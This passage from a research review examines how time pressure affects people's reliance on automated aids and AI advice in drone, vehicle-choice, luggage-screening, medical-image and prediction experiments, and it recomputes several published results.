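Liu, Ghatas and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of System Reliability and Time Pressure on Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*, varied both the aid's reliability and the time limit. The 24 students in the experiment supervised a simulated drone that took pictures along its route. The aid drew red boxes around what it classed as targets, and the students had 5 or 10 seconds to correct the boxes and then accept or reject the result. The aid was right 40% or 80% of the time, and nobody told the students which. Meanwhile, they had to handle intruding aircraft, proposed route changes and warning lights.

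Liu and colleagues report that students were more accurate with a 5-second limit than with a 10-second one (p = .016), and suggest that the longer limit left them less engaged. The averages in the paper don't match its statistical tests, so the result is uncertain support for Rice's claim that haste can help.

| Aid reliability | Accuracy with 5 seconds | Accuracy with 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 84.9% | 86.0% |
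| 80% | 85.5% | 77.8% |

Recomputing the sums of squares (the variation each factor accounts for) from these averages gives 263 for the time limit and 341 for reliability. The paper prints these two numbers the other way round, and its results for the time spent on each image have the same swap. Either the two factors' names are reversed in the tests, or two conditions are mislabelled in the tables of averages. The first seems more likely, because the conditions labelled "5 seconds" have the shorter and less variable response times, as a 5-second cap would produce. In that case, the significant result is that students were less accurate with the more reliable aid (81.7%) than with the less reliable one (85.4%), and the time limit had no significant effect on accuracy (p = .069).

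Whichever reading is right, accuracy doesn't measure how much the students depended on the aid. When time ran out, the software accepted the aid's boxes, so timeouts counted as agreement. If a student accepted the boxes on 60% of the images they finished and ran out of time on 20% of all images, their recorded agreement would be 68%. Timeouts may have been rare, since the students averaged only 2.4 to 2.8 seconds per image, but in that case even the 5-second limit can't have put them under much pressure.

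### Choosing a vehicle in 12 or 25 seconds

Monica Tatasciore and Shayne Loft at the University of Western Australia ran a more direct test in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (2024). An aid recommended one vehicle for each mission, and participants accepted or rejected the advice. They had 25 seconds under low time pressure and 12 seconds under high. Tatasciore and Loft also varied transparency, the field's term for how much of the aid's reasoning the display showed.

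*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), a later study from the same laboratory, describes an adapted version of the task. Two vehicles are available, and each has a score for travel time, for how easily others can discover it, and for fuel consumption. Lower scores are better. Each of these three capabilities has a weight, and up to three environmental factors on the vehicles' paths raise or lower the scores.

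In a made-up mission, travel time and discoverability each have a weight of 45% and fuel has 10%. Vehicle 1 is faster and harder to discover, while vehicle 2 uses less fuel, so vehicle 1 wins by 90 to 10 before weather is counted. A storm on vehicle 1's path adds ten minutes to its trip and makes it the slower vehicle, so vehicle 2 wins by 55 to 45. If the aid leaves out the storm, it recommends vehicle 1, and the participant can notice the mistake only by finding the storm on the map, adding the ten minutes and comparing the totals again.

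When students in the later study had up to 25 seconds, they took about 14 seconds to reach a correct decision without the aid and 11 or 12 seconds with it. A 12-second limit is therefore close to the average time the task requires and would cut many decisions short.

Tatasciore and Loft found that participants used the advice less accurately under the tighter limit and reported a higher workload. Accuracy here covers both accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, so a drop doesn't by itself mean that people relied on the aid more. Haste can also make people worse at telling wrong advice from correct advice, which can lead them to accept more wrong advice even if they don't rely on the aid more.

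Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, summarise the Australian result as reduced detection of the aid's errors. In their own experiment, 36 military cadets and officers had 15 or 4 seconds to decide on a simulated drone strike, with or without an AI's recommendation. They expected time pressure to increase overreliance, but the only effect they report on the share of attacks is from the type of scenario. That share is an insensitive measure of reliance. In the clear-cut scenarios, people attacked 96% or 2% of the time, which left little room for change. In the morally difficult ones, following the AI more closely would not change the share if it recommended attacking about as often as people did anyway. Participants felt slightly less responsible under the shorter limit (70.8 against 73.3 under the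 longer one, on a scale from −100 to 100), and working with the AI also lowered the rating, from 75.2 to 69.1.

### Showing the aid's reasoning

When the vehicle aid is set to show more of its reasoning, its recommendation comes with a bar graph of its calculations. Symbols above each bar mark the environmental factors that the aid took into account. In the made-up mission, the storm symbol would be missing above vehicle 1's bar, so a participant could spot the mistake by comparing the graph with the map, without doing any arithmetic. This should help participants who are short of time.

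Tatasciore and Loft found that showing more of the aid's reasoning improved its use overall but did not offset the effect of haste. Hurried participants may well have benefited from seeing the reasoning, but not enough to close the gap with people who had more time.

The gain also came mainly from the wrong place for a remedy against overreliance. Participants accepted more right advice, with less improvement in rejecting wrong advice. The later study, which used a 75% reliable aid, gives a sense of the size. These are the results for the 64 students who received no extra information about the aid's confidence:

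| Reasoning shown | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Criterion | Ideal criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less | 85% | 28% | −0.23 | −0.61 |
| More | 91% | 27% | −0.40 | −0.50 |

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, pooled six of the laboratory's vehicle experiments, including the one with time pressure, and found the same pattern. They also found that displaying the aid's reasoning makes people more inclined to agree with it, which they consider a possible drawback.

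The last two columns of the table suggest a more favorable interpretation. A negative criterion means leaning towards accepting the aid's advice. Some leaning is sensible when the aid is right three times out of four, and the last column gives the ideal criterion for these students' sensitivity. The students leaned too little in both conditions, and the extra reasoning brought them closer to the ideal. This assumes that accepting wrong advice is no worse than rejecting right advice. If it were about a quarter worse, the students who saw more reasoning would have leaned by the right amount.

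Lack of time can't be the only reason people miss errors that the display makes visible. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues gave 193 people a full minute per mission and an aid that was 65% or 90% reliable. Showing more of the aid's reasoning kept people from rejecting too much of the weaker aid's correct advice, but not from accepting the stronger aid's wrong advice. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people don't check a good aid's reasoning closely, however well the display presents it. When Tatasciore and colleagues let students choose, the students asked for the fuller display on only about 40% of missions. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) reports that the extra information improved accuracy only for people with better control of their attention.

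Explanations may help more in tasks where they are easier to check. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and one of the three forms of pressure was a bonus for correct answers within a time limit. Explanations sometimes reduced the harm from pressure. Swaroop and colleagues gave their participants an easily verified explanation with every recommendation, so their alien-medicine experiments can't show whether the explanations helped.

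### How far the results carry over to detection

The aid always names a vehicle and is never silent, so its wrong advice is neither a false alarm nor a miss, and compliance and reliance in the narrow senses don't apply. The Australian researchers use the terms of signal detection theory, but in their papers a "hit" means accepting right advice and a "false alarm" means accepting wrong advice. Their d′ measures how well people tell good advice from bad, so it can't be compared with the d′ from luggage screening, which measures how well people tell bags with weapons from bags without.

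A participant who finds a mistake in the vehicle aid's calculations can't be sure that its advice is wrong, whereas a searcher who finds a gun knows at once that an "absent" recommendation is wrong. The researchers deliberately included harmless mistakes on 10% of the missions with correct advice. With a 75% reliable aid, the advice is therefore wrong on 77% of the missions that contain a mistake (25 / 32.5). To be certain, the participant has to finish the calculation.

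A simple model shows how haste can increase overreliance. Suppose a person completes a share s of the check and accepts the advice unless they have found a decisive mistake. They then accept wrong advice with probability 1 − s, and their accuracy is r + (1 − r)s, where r is the probability that the advice is right. With r = 0.75, someone who completes three quarters of the check accepts 25% of the wrong advice and gets 94% right. If haste cuts the check to one half, they accept 50% of the wrong advice and still get 87.5% right. Their overreliance doubles, although they follow the same sensible rule and lose only about six points of accuracy.

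The higher workload under a tight limit further complicates the comparison. Participants in the vehicle task have to keep weights and adjusted scores in mind, and may drop one of them under pressure. Participants in Liu and colleagues' study also rated their workload higher with 5 seconds than with 10 (38 against 34 out of 100), a borderline significant difference. Higher workload can worsen performance even without a shorter deadline. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, found that prompting operators to consider new plans more often raised their workload and made the whole system perform worse.

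Some of the apparent effect of time may therefore be an effect of load. Tatasciore and colleagues note that displaying the aid's reasoning doesn't seem to offset the negative effects of a second task either. An experiment could separate the effects of time and load by giving one group 12 seconds per mission and another 25 seconds plus an equally demanding second task, then comparing how much wrong advice each group accepts.

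## Luggage screening and medical image search, 2020 to 2024

Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey, at the Technical University of Berlin, returned to detection tasks with five experiments on time pressure, published in three papers (one with Lydia Heilmann). They reported no benefit from a shorter time limit, though it sometimes did no harm.

### Advice before or after the inspection

In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) had each person inspect X-ray images of bags under two time limits, 4.5 and 9 seconds per image. Some people had no aid, some had a highly reliable one and some had a less reliable one. In the first experiment, the aid's recommendation appeared before people inspected the bag. In the second, people inspected the bag, then saw the recommendation and made their final decision.

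The shorter time limit lowered performance with and without an aid when the advice came before the inspection, but only for people without an aid when it came afterward. Performance did not improve under the shorter limit in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

The second result doesn't show that hurried people followed the aid more often, because an aid reduces the effect of haste on accuracy even if people follow it equally often under both time limits. The answers they copy don't depend on how well they searched. Suppose people copy a 95% reliable aid on 80% of trials, and haste lowers their unaided accuracy from 90% to 75%. Their accuracy with the aid then falls only from 94% to 91%, and an experiment can easily miss a difference of three points. To stay at 94%, they would have to copy the aid on 95% of trials.

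A score that doesn't fall under time pressure can still be low. Someone who always copies a 60% reliable aid gets 40% of the answers wrong, whether rushed or not. This may be why the loss disappeared with the less reliable aid too. Salatino and colleagues describe participants as agreeing with many of the aid's incorrect recommendations, which would fit this explanation, but their description doesn't compare the two time limits.

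If people had followed the aid as often in the first experiment, it should have reduced the effect of haste there too. So they probably gave the advice less weight when it came before the search. One possible reason is that people who get the advice after searching already know whether they found anything, and can follow the aid if they ran out of time. People who get it before searching may trust what they have just seen, or failed to see, over a recommendation from several seconds earlier.

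Rieger and Manzey conclude that an aid can reduce the harm from time pressure only if its advice comes after the person has made their own assessment. They base this on a comparison between two separate experiments, so other differences between the experiments may have contributed to the result.

### Uncovering a bag with the mouse

The 2021 luggage experiment used a movable window to try to measure how much of a bag people looked at before answering, which their scores don't show. The window covered about 6% of the image, enough to show a whole gun or knife, and each patch went grey again once the window had moved on. The software added up the share of the image that a person had uncovered, which Rieger and colleagues call the search amount. The absolute figures mean little, because the bags didn't fill the image and nobody needed to search the empty margins, but differences between conditions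 are informative.

The predictions came from a simple model of visual search in which people inspect items one at a time and stop when they find a target. In this model, people have to search the whole bag before they can answer "absent", so a deadline should shorten searches most when the bag contains no target.

Hurried people gave up earlier, even though they moved the window faster. On target-free bags they uncovered 13.8% of the image per second, against 9.3% for people with more time. Overall, people uncovered an average of 47% of the image when there was no target and 27% when there was one. The difference was 22.7 percentage points with a 10-second limit and 16.8 with a 5-second limit. Jason McCarley found a similar effect in a 2009 study of eye movements. People told to search X-rays quickly inspected less of the image and made fewer and shorter fixations. The similarity is some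 evidence that using the mouse doesn't distort the search too badly, although it does deprive people of peripheral vision.

Search amount is useful here because it separates dependence on an aid from agreement with it. If people rely on an aid instead of searching, they should uncover less of the image when they have one. The Berlin participants uncovered less of target-free bags when they had the aid. The gap in search amount between bags without and with a target was 22.0 points when they worked alone and 18.0 with the aid. If haste increases dependence, the aid should have reduced the search more in the 5-second group than in the 10-second group. Rieger and colleagues found no such interaction in search amount or any other measure, but with 45 people in two separate groups, they could have detected only a fairly large one.

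The table compares the two groups' performance with the aid's. The figures for people are averages over trials with and without the aid, and the miss and false-alarm rates are calculated from the averages in the paper.

| | 10 seconds | 5 seconds | Aid alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.4% | 83.7% | 85% |
| Misses | 5.7% | 15.1% | 3.3% |
| False alarms | 13.5% | 17.5% | 26.7% |
| Sensitivity | 2.81 | 1.96 | 2.59 |
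| Criterion | −0.24 | −0.05 | −0.56 |

The sensitivity measure, d_a, is a variant of d′ that allows the evidence to vary more on bags with a target than on bags without. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) cites recent evidence that d_a suits such tasks better than d′. Because d_a gives more weight to the hit rate than to the false-alarm rate, a rise in misses lowers it more than an equal rise in false alarms does.

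The aid itself slightly reduced people's accuracy, from 88.3% to 86.3%. Their miss rate stayed at about 10%, even though the aid correctly flagged 29 of every 30 weapons, and their false-alarm rate rose from about 13% to 17%. People must therefore have accepted about 15 in every 100 of the aid's false alarms that they would not have raised by themselves, assuming that a green cue didn't lead them to raise more.

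There is no sign that hurrying made this worse, but the experiment could hardly have shown whether hurried people miss the same weapons as an aid. The aid missed only two weapons per participant, both near the end of a block, for a total of 90 such trials.

Hurried people did adopt one shortcut, which was to look where weapons usually appeared. In each half of the experiment, 70% of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. With 5 seconds, people were 4.8 points more accurate when the weapon was in that quarter than when it was elsewhere. With 10 seconds, the location made no difference. This complicates Rice's idea that people under pressure fall back on a simple rule, because the Berlin participants could also have simply done what the aid recommended, and haste had no measurable effect on their use of that rule.

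The 5-second group also thought less of the aid than the 10-second group did, which gave them little reason to follow it more. In the questionnaires that Rieger and colleagues gave after the aided half, the 5-second group rated the aid's usefulness at 2.68 on a four-point scale, compared with 3.15 in the 10-second group, and its reliability at 2.43, compared with 2.73.

### How much of the rise in misses comes from the scoring rule

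Haste raised the miss rate by 9.4 points and the false-alarm rate by only 4.0. Rieger and colleagues conclude that hurried people needed more evidence before they answered "present". But part of the difference may come from the rule that counted unanswered bags as "absent".

The paper does not report how many bags went unanswered, but its analysis of response times implies an upper limit. That analysis covers 73.7% of trials. It includes only correct answers given in time, and excludes one participant and all very fast or very slow answers. About 87.3% of trials were correct, so at most 13.6% were both correct and unanswered. An unanswered trial can be correct only if the bag has no target, and half the bags had none, so people left at most about 27% of the target-free bags unanswered. Most of these were probably in the 5-second group, where correct "absent" answers took 4.0 seconds on average.

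For bags with a weapon, the share left unanswered is limited only by the miss rate. If the 10-second group always answered in time, the 5-second group would have had to leave only 10% of these bags unanswered for the rule to produce the whole rise in misses, which is quite possible.

The next table shows how the 5-second group would have scored on the bags they did answer, under three assumptions about the rest. (It uses ordinary d′ and average rates, so the sensitivities differ a little from the published ones.)

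| Unanswered, with weapon | Unanswered, without weapon | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.9% | 17.5% | 1.97 | −0.05 |
| 5% | 10% | 89.4% | 19.4% | 2.11 | −0.19 |
| 10% | 20% | 94.3% | 21.9% | 2.36 | −0.40 |

With 10 seconds, d′ was 2.68 and the criterion was −0.24. So haste lowers sensitivity under all three assumptions, though under the last one the loss is less than half as large as it first appears. The change in criterion is much less certain. If people left 10% and 20% of the bags unanswered, they were more willing than the 10-second group to answer "present" on the bags they finished, which is the opposite of the published conclusion.

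Many of these misses would have occurred under any scoring rule, because somebody who has searched for five seconds and found nothing will usually answer "absent". Everyone knew that running out of time counted as "absent", so waiting was a valid way to give that answer. One participant in the 5-second group let the time run out on every target-free bag.

The rule of scoring a timeout as "absent" does change the result for people who were about to go along with an alarm. They had to press a key before time ran out, while people who wanted to go along with a green cue could do nothing. This aid's alarms were right 78% of the time (29 of 37). In the search model used for the first experiments, with this aid's error rates, someone who has found nothing should still accept an alarm unless they have searched more than 72% of the bag. So hurried people who ran out of time while the display was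 still red should often have answered "present". If haste did make people more inclined to comply, the rule would have hidden part of the effect.

Other laboratories have used the same rule where it had less effect on the results. Chavaillaz and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, also scored unanswered bags as "absent", but gave people 20 seconds for each bag. The rule affects results most in experiments on time pressure, where the experimenter deliberately makes people run out of time.

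### Letters in simulated medical images

In the third paper, *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (online in 2022, in print in 2024), Rieger and Manzey used a simulated medical image instead of luggage. People searched it for target letters, either alone or with a highly reliable aid. The researchers again used the mouse to measure search.

*A global and local perspective of interruption frequency* (Radović, Rieger and Manzey, 2022) describes a version of this task from the same laboratory. Each image contains ten white letters at random positions under visual noise with the statistical texture of a mammogram. In half the images all ten letters are F, and in the other half one is an E. People can do the task without medical training, and the experimenter can produce as many new images as needed, whereas the luggage experimenters had only 32 different bags with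 weapons and had to rotate them.

The time limit could change from one image to the next in the first time-pressure experiment, but stayed the same for a whole block in the second. Comparing the two helps test whether people need to settle into a habit of following the aid, which should be easier when a whole block is fast than when fast and slow images are mixed.

In both experiments, people were less sensitive under high time pressure when they worked without the aid, but time pressure had no negative effect when they had it. People also searched less when they were in a hurry, and less when they had the aid. Rieger and Manzey take this to mean that people followed the aid without thoroughly checking it.

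This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 paper's conclusion that an aid reduces the harm from haste only if its advice comes after the person's own assessment. An aid can shorten a search only if people have its advice before they finish searching. So advice available during the search protected people from the effect of haste in the letter task, but not in the luggage task, and the timing of the advice can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps people follow an aid more readily when looking for an E in noise than for a knife, which they feel they would recognise.

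The letter experiments also don't show whether time pressure increases dependence on the aid, since people who copied the aid equally often under both time limits could have produced the same scores. People searched less under the shorter limit, but so would people who ignored the aid. A better measure would be how much more the aid reduced searching under the shorter limit than under the longer one.

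### Why hurried people stay below the aid

In the letter experiments, people using the aid were less sensitive than the aid alone at every time limit. This doesn't fit well with the idea that they simply followed the aid. They must have overruled it, and been wrong more often than right when they did.

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* gives three reasons for this habit. People responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, they underestimate how good the aid is even after seeing the statistics, and they trust human judgement more than a machine's. A deadline gives people less time to look for grounds to overrule the aid, but it removes none of these reasons, so they are no less willing to act on what they find.

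There may also be a purely perceptual reason. The earlier search model assumed that people never mistake a harmless object for a target. Suppose now that they sometimes do. They accept every alarm from the aid. When the aid raises no alarm, they search a share s of the image and answer "present" if they think they have found something. Let k be the chance that a complete search of a target-free image produces such a false discovery, and let half the images contain a target. If the aid is right with probability r on both kinds of image, then

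accuracy = r + s[(1 − r) − rk] / 2

The first term in the square brackets is the gain from catching the aid's misses, and the second is the loss from false discoveries. With r = 0.95, the two cancel when k is about 5.3%. When k is higher, any searching lowers the score.

| False discoveries in a complete search | Whole image searched | Half searched | A quarter searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.5% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
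| 5% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.0% |
| 13% | 91.3% | 93.2% | 94.1% |

The last row uses roughly the false-alarm rate of people working alone in the luggage experiment. Someone with that rate should never overrule a 95% reliable aid on ordinary evidence when it raises no alarm. If they do, they perform worse than the aid at every time limit, as people did in the letter task.

The same row also shows how Rice could have found an improvement. A person who can search only a quarter of the image has fewer chances to make false discoveries, and scores 94.1% instead of 91.3%. But if haste also makes people more likely to mistake an F for an E, k rises as s falls, and the benefit shrinks or disappears. In the luggage experiment, hurried people searched less of the target-free bags but raised more false alarms, which suggests that they also judged what they saw less accurately.

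Even under this model, people who often make false discoveries can't do better than the aid. Rice and Keller's hurried participants did as well as their aid or better, so they would need to have had a low rate of false discoveries or overruled the aid very rarely.

### Comparing the Berlin and New Mexico results

Rice claims that haste makes people depend on an aid more, and that this improves their performance when the aid is good. The Berlin experiments directly contradict the second claim. They provide less evidence on the first, because only the 2021 paper reports a clear test, and that test used a fairly weak aid and a scoring rule that discourages compliance.

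Rieger and colleagues suggest that the weak aid may explain why they found no increase in dependence. Their participants were more accurate alone (88.3%) than the aid was (85%), so it made sense not to depend on it too much. This argument is good for the 10-second group but weaker for the 5-second group, whose overall accuracy of 83.7% was slightly below the aid's. Copying the aid every time would have raised that group's accuracy by a little over one percentage point and cut its misses from 15% to 3%. But participants were unlikely to notice a one-point advantage when their only feedback was a percentage at the end of each block.

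This explanation doesn't extend to the other two papers, even if it holds for that experiment. Both papers included a highly reliable aid, and people did worse than the aid alone, always in the letter task and mostly in the luggage task. In the first luggage experiment of 2020, haste lowered performance even with the highly reliable aid, the situation in which Rice had found a benefit. So the two laboratories can't disagree mainly because the aid was no better than the person.

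The order of advice also fails to explain the difference between the Berlin and New Mexico results, though it may explain why the two luggage experiments of 2020 differ from each other. Rice and colleagues say their unhurried participants had more time to evaluate the recommendations, which suggests that the advice was on the screen while the time was running. The closest match in Berlin is the experiment that gave the advice first. If order explained the difference, the aid should have protected participants from the effects of haste in that experiment, but it gave no protection. Late advice does seem to help hurried people elsewhere. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, gave advice after a first judgement and found the largest improvements at the shortest viewing times.

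In Rice's own retention study, students kept complying with the aid after the time pressure ended. The same people worked under both limits in the 2020 and 2022 papers, so a habit they picked up on fast trials could have carried over to slow ones and hidden the difference. The 2021 experiment used separate groups, which avoids this problem, but its aid was only 85% reliable. None of the Berlin experiments gave a highly reliable aid to one group that always hurried and another that never did. Still, carry-over doesn't explain the results well. If people had kept following the aid, their scores should have been close to the aid's under both limits, and haste should not have lowered their scores in the first luggage experiment, as it did.

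This leaves the severity of the deadline and the difficulty of the task as possible explanations. Rieger and colleagues think that the earlier studies used much stronger time pressure, which may have forced people to depend on the aid. Their own 5-second group still felt pressed, rating the time pressure at about 17 without the aid and 18 with it on 20-step scales, compared with about 12 in the 10-second group. But people in the 10-second group took an average of only 3.1 seconds to find a weapon and 6.5 seconds to decide correctly that there wasn't one. A 5-second limit therefore gives most people enough time to search a typical bag with a weapon, but not a typical bag without one. Under a much shorter limit, they would have little evidence except the aid's recommendation.

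The bags in the Berlin luggage images were cluttered, but the guns and knives appeared at an easy angle with little overlap, so a weapon was easy to recognise once somebody had uncovered the right patch. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* found that time pressure helped less when targets were easy to find, so easy images could have reduced the benefit in Berlin as well. But the letter task was hard enough for time pressure to lower people's sensitivity when they worked alone, and it still didn't improve their performance with the aid.

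The existing data can't separate these last two reasons, because a given limit is milder when the search is easy. Each Berlin experiment compared only two limits, and the luggage experiments used the same limits for everyone. *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior* (2026), a virtual-reality study, distinguishes uniform limits from limits fitted to each person's speed on untimed trials. Five seconds may be enough time for a fast searcher but far too little for a slow one, so an average over both could hide an effect that occurs only in slow searchers. Limits fitted to both the person and the kind of target would avoid these problems.

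If the severity of the deadline turns out to be the explanation, the New Mexico result would be real but would apply mainly when people have so little time to look that they can contribute almost nothing of their own.

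## AI recommendations under time limits in prediction, puzzle and text tasks, 2020 to 2025

The researchers in New Mexico and Berlin were psychologists who study alarms and inspection work. Around 2020, researchers in human-computer interaction began studying the same question, usually with a machine-learning model or a scripted imitation of one. Their participants predicted exam results, solved logic puzzles or judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Swaroop and colleagues' alien puzzles and a study of hotel reviews gave mixed results, but some researchers now treat the question as settled. *Offloading Score* (2026), which tests a measure of how much work programmers hand over to AI tools, cites both studies as part of the "robust evidence" that time pressure increases reliance. It therefore expects a valid measure to be higher for people with one hour than for people with four.

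### How long it takes to overrule wrong advice

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass or fail a class. The workers saw ten facts about each student, such as past failures, absences and weekly hours of study, and the prediction of a logistic regression, a simple statistical model. They first practised on 15 students, for whom the model was right 85% of the time, then judged 36 more. Each block of nine students had a time limit of 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student. Workers could not move on before the time was up, so they gained nothing by agreeing quickly with the model.

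In each block, the researchers deliberately included two false predictions by picking students whom the model had classified correctly and showing the opposite answer. People rejected 48% of these false predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The fitted slope is about one percentage point per second, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 1.8, so 15 extra seconds could add from 1.5 to 27 points. On the other seven students in each block, people disagreed with the model about 10% of the time at every time limit.

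So extra time helped people reject planted errors without making them reject advice in general. The model's own errors seem to have been harder to catch. Its displayed predictions were right for 21 of the 36 students, so it made seven errors of its own in addition to the eight planted ones. If people disagreed with only 10% of the other 28 predictions, they rejected at most 40% of the model's own errors, even if every disagreement was with an error. A model usually goes wrong on students with misleading records, which also mislead people.

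Rastogi and colleagues attribute the effect of time to anchoring, the tendency to start from a given answer and adjust too little. They express it as a distorted version of Bayes' rule:

odds of a pass = (evidence from the record)^α × (evidence from the AI)^β × (prior odds)^γ

Each kind of evidence is expressed as a ratio of how likely it would be if the student passed to how likely it would be if the student failed. If all three exponents are 1, the person reasons correctly. A β above 1 means they give the AI too much weight.

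Suppose passing and failing are equally likely beforehand, and each fact against the AI's prediction is worth odds of 2 to 1. Someone who believes the AI is right 85% of the time should give its prediction odds of 85 to 15, or 5.7 to 1. Overruling it takes three contrary facts (8 to 1), because two give only 4 to 1. A person who has had time to take in only two facts should therefore accept the prediction, even without anchoring. With β at 1.5, the AI's prediction is worth 13.5 to 1, and the person needs four contrary facts to overrule it.

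Both anchoring and a lack of evidence lead to agreement with the AI, which is what Rastogi and colleagues measured, so the time limit may simply have kept people from reading enough. Some of the overreliance also came from the practice round, where people learned to expect 85% accuracy from the model. The predictions they were then shown were right only 58% of the time. Had they expected 58%, a single contrary fact would have been enough reason to disagree with the AI. Nobody in this experiment worked without the AI, so the results can't show how much worse people's own predictions became with a 10-second limit.

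A follow-up with 479 people gives reason to doubt that extra time alone improves accuracy much. The AI now used only seven of the ten facts and was right for 60% of students. One group got 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high, while another got about 18 seconds every time. When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, the first group was right 37.5% of the time and the second 36.4%. If each extra second had raised accuracy by one percentage point, the groups would have differed by seven or eight points.

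Varying the time and also telling people whether the AI's confidence was low or high raised the figure to 43.8%. People who also had 25 seconds but worked without the AI got 61.8% on the same cases.

People with 10 seconds for the high-confidence predictions also agreed with them less often (84%) than people who had 18 seconds for every prediction (88%). Rastogi and colleagues suspect that long limits on the doubtful cases made the AI seem worse than it was, so people came to distrust it. If so, people treat a time limit as a hint about the aid as well as a constraint.

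The people who worked without the AI still matched its predictions 62.3% of the time. They were right 61.9% of the time, so they would have matched it only 52% of the time if their errors had been independent of the AI's. They and the AI must often have been wrong about the same students.

### When the person's own answer comes first

In these experiments the AI's prediction was on the screen from the start. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, instead had people make their own judgement before seeing the prediction. The study set separate time limits for the first look and the final decision, in a spatial reasoning task and a count estimation task. The effect of a shorter first look depended on the task, but people were more likely to follow the AI when they had more time for the final decision.

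Most researchers expect the opposite, but the experiment's design can explain the result. When the AI's advice comes first, people who run out of time can fall back on it. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, participants already had their own answer when they saw the advice. To follow the AI, they had to notice the disagreement, consider whether the AI might be right and give up their first answer, all of which takes time. Time pressure therefore favours the first answer, which needs no further work, and Cao and colleagues found that people generally kept it.

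A made-up case shows what this does to accuracy. Let the person be right 70% of the time and the AI 85%, with two possible answers and independent errors. They disagree on 36% of trials, and the AI is right on 71% of those. The person switches to the AI's answer on some share of the disagreements, without being able to tell good advice from bad:

| Disagreements on which the person switches | Final accuracy | AI's errors in the final answers |
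|---|---|---|
| 60% | 79% | 72% |
| 30% | 74.5% | 51% |

If a short final phase halves how often people switch to the AI's answer, they repeat fewer of its errors but also get more answers wrong. Cao and colleagues' result concerns how often people followed the AI in general, so the additional following could have improved their answers, caused errors or both.

If a short first look lowers a person's own accuracy from 70% to 60%, disagreements with the AI rise from 36% to 43% of trials, and the share of disagreements in which the AI is right rises to 79%. A person who switches in the same share of disagreements as before will change more answers, which can look like a greater willingness to follow the AI. Switching in a larger share of disagreements would also make sense, but only people who realise how poor their first answer was have a reason to do so. Realising this may be easier in some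 tasks than in others, which could explain why the effect of the first look varied.

Swaroop and colleagues compared the two orders of advice directly. Each alien in their study came with a list of symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. Of the two acceptable medicines, the one that used more of the symptoms earned full marks and the other earned half. The researchers scripted the AI to recommend the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%, for an average score of 70%.

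In the second experiment, 316 people each worked through one 20-minute block. The timed group differed from the untimed group only in seeing two clocks. Both groups were told to treat as many aliens as possible. "Bad advice" in the table means a wrong or second-best recommendation. In the mixed condition, people got no advice, early advice or late advice at random.

| Advice | Clocks | Accuracy | Seconds per alien | Bad advice accepted |
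|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 66% | 86 | – |
| None | Yes | 51% | 44 | – |
| Before the person's answer | No | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| Before the person's answer | Yes | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| After a first answer | No | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| After a first answer | Yes | 76% | 55 | 44% |
| Mixed | No | 73% | 76 | 50% |
| Mixed | Yes | 73% | 54 | 44% |

The clocks raised overreliance by 18 points (p = .008) when advice came first and by 8 points when it came after a first answer. Among people with clocks, those who got the advice first accepted significantly more bad advice than those who got it later. Without clocks, the kinds of assistance didn't differ significantly. This fits the Berlin luggage experiments, in which late advice protected hurried people better than early advice did. But the two increases differ by only 10 points, with a standard error of about 9 (calculated from the published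 standard errors), so the effect of haste could be the same in both orders.

The late-advice figures do not contradict Cao and colleagues' findings either. Swaroop and colleagues also recommended a time of 20 seconds for the revision, so participants were under time pressure in both phases. Pressure on the first answer may have increased reliance on the AI while pressure on the revision reduced it.

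Part of the 18-point rise may be coincidence, because a hurried person might well stop at the first medicine that works, which is sometimes the second-best. Swaroop and colleagues don't report how often the group without an AI chose the medicine the AI would have recommended.

Accuracy fell by only 3 points, which is surprisingly little given the extra overreliance. Bad advice made up 40% of recommendations, so accepting it 18 percentage points more often should have lowered accuracy by 3.6 to 7.2 points if people would otherwise have found the best medicine. Either people did a little better on the trials where the AI was right, or they would have missed the best medicine anyway. The second explanation is quite likely, since the accuracy of people without an AI fell by 15 points.

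Early advice also saved a lot of time. At the average speeds in the table, a person with clocks could treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes with early advice and 22 with late advice. Multiplying by accuracy gives about 22 points with early advice and 17 with late advice. However, the person would also accept about seven bad recommendations with early advice, compared with four with late advice. Early advice is therefore better for treating as many patients as possible, but not if a single wrong medicine could be fatal.

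Without clocks, people in the mixed condition, who got early advice only sometimes, overrelied on it more than people who always got it. Earlier researchers had found a similar "scarcity effect", in which people rely more on advice they see less often. With clocks, the two groups overrelied on early advice to a similar degree, perhaps because time pressure had already increased overreliance.

### Habits that outlast the clock

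The first of the two alien experiments gave a much weaker result. Its 159 participants each worked four five-minute shifts, with clocks in every other shift.

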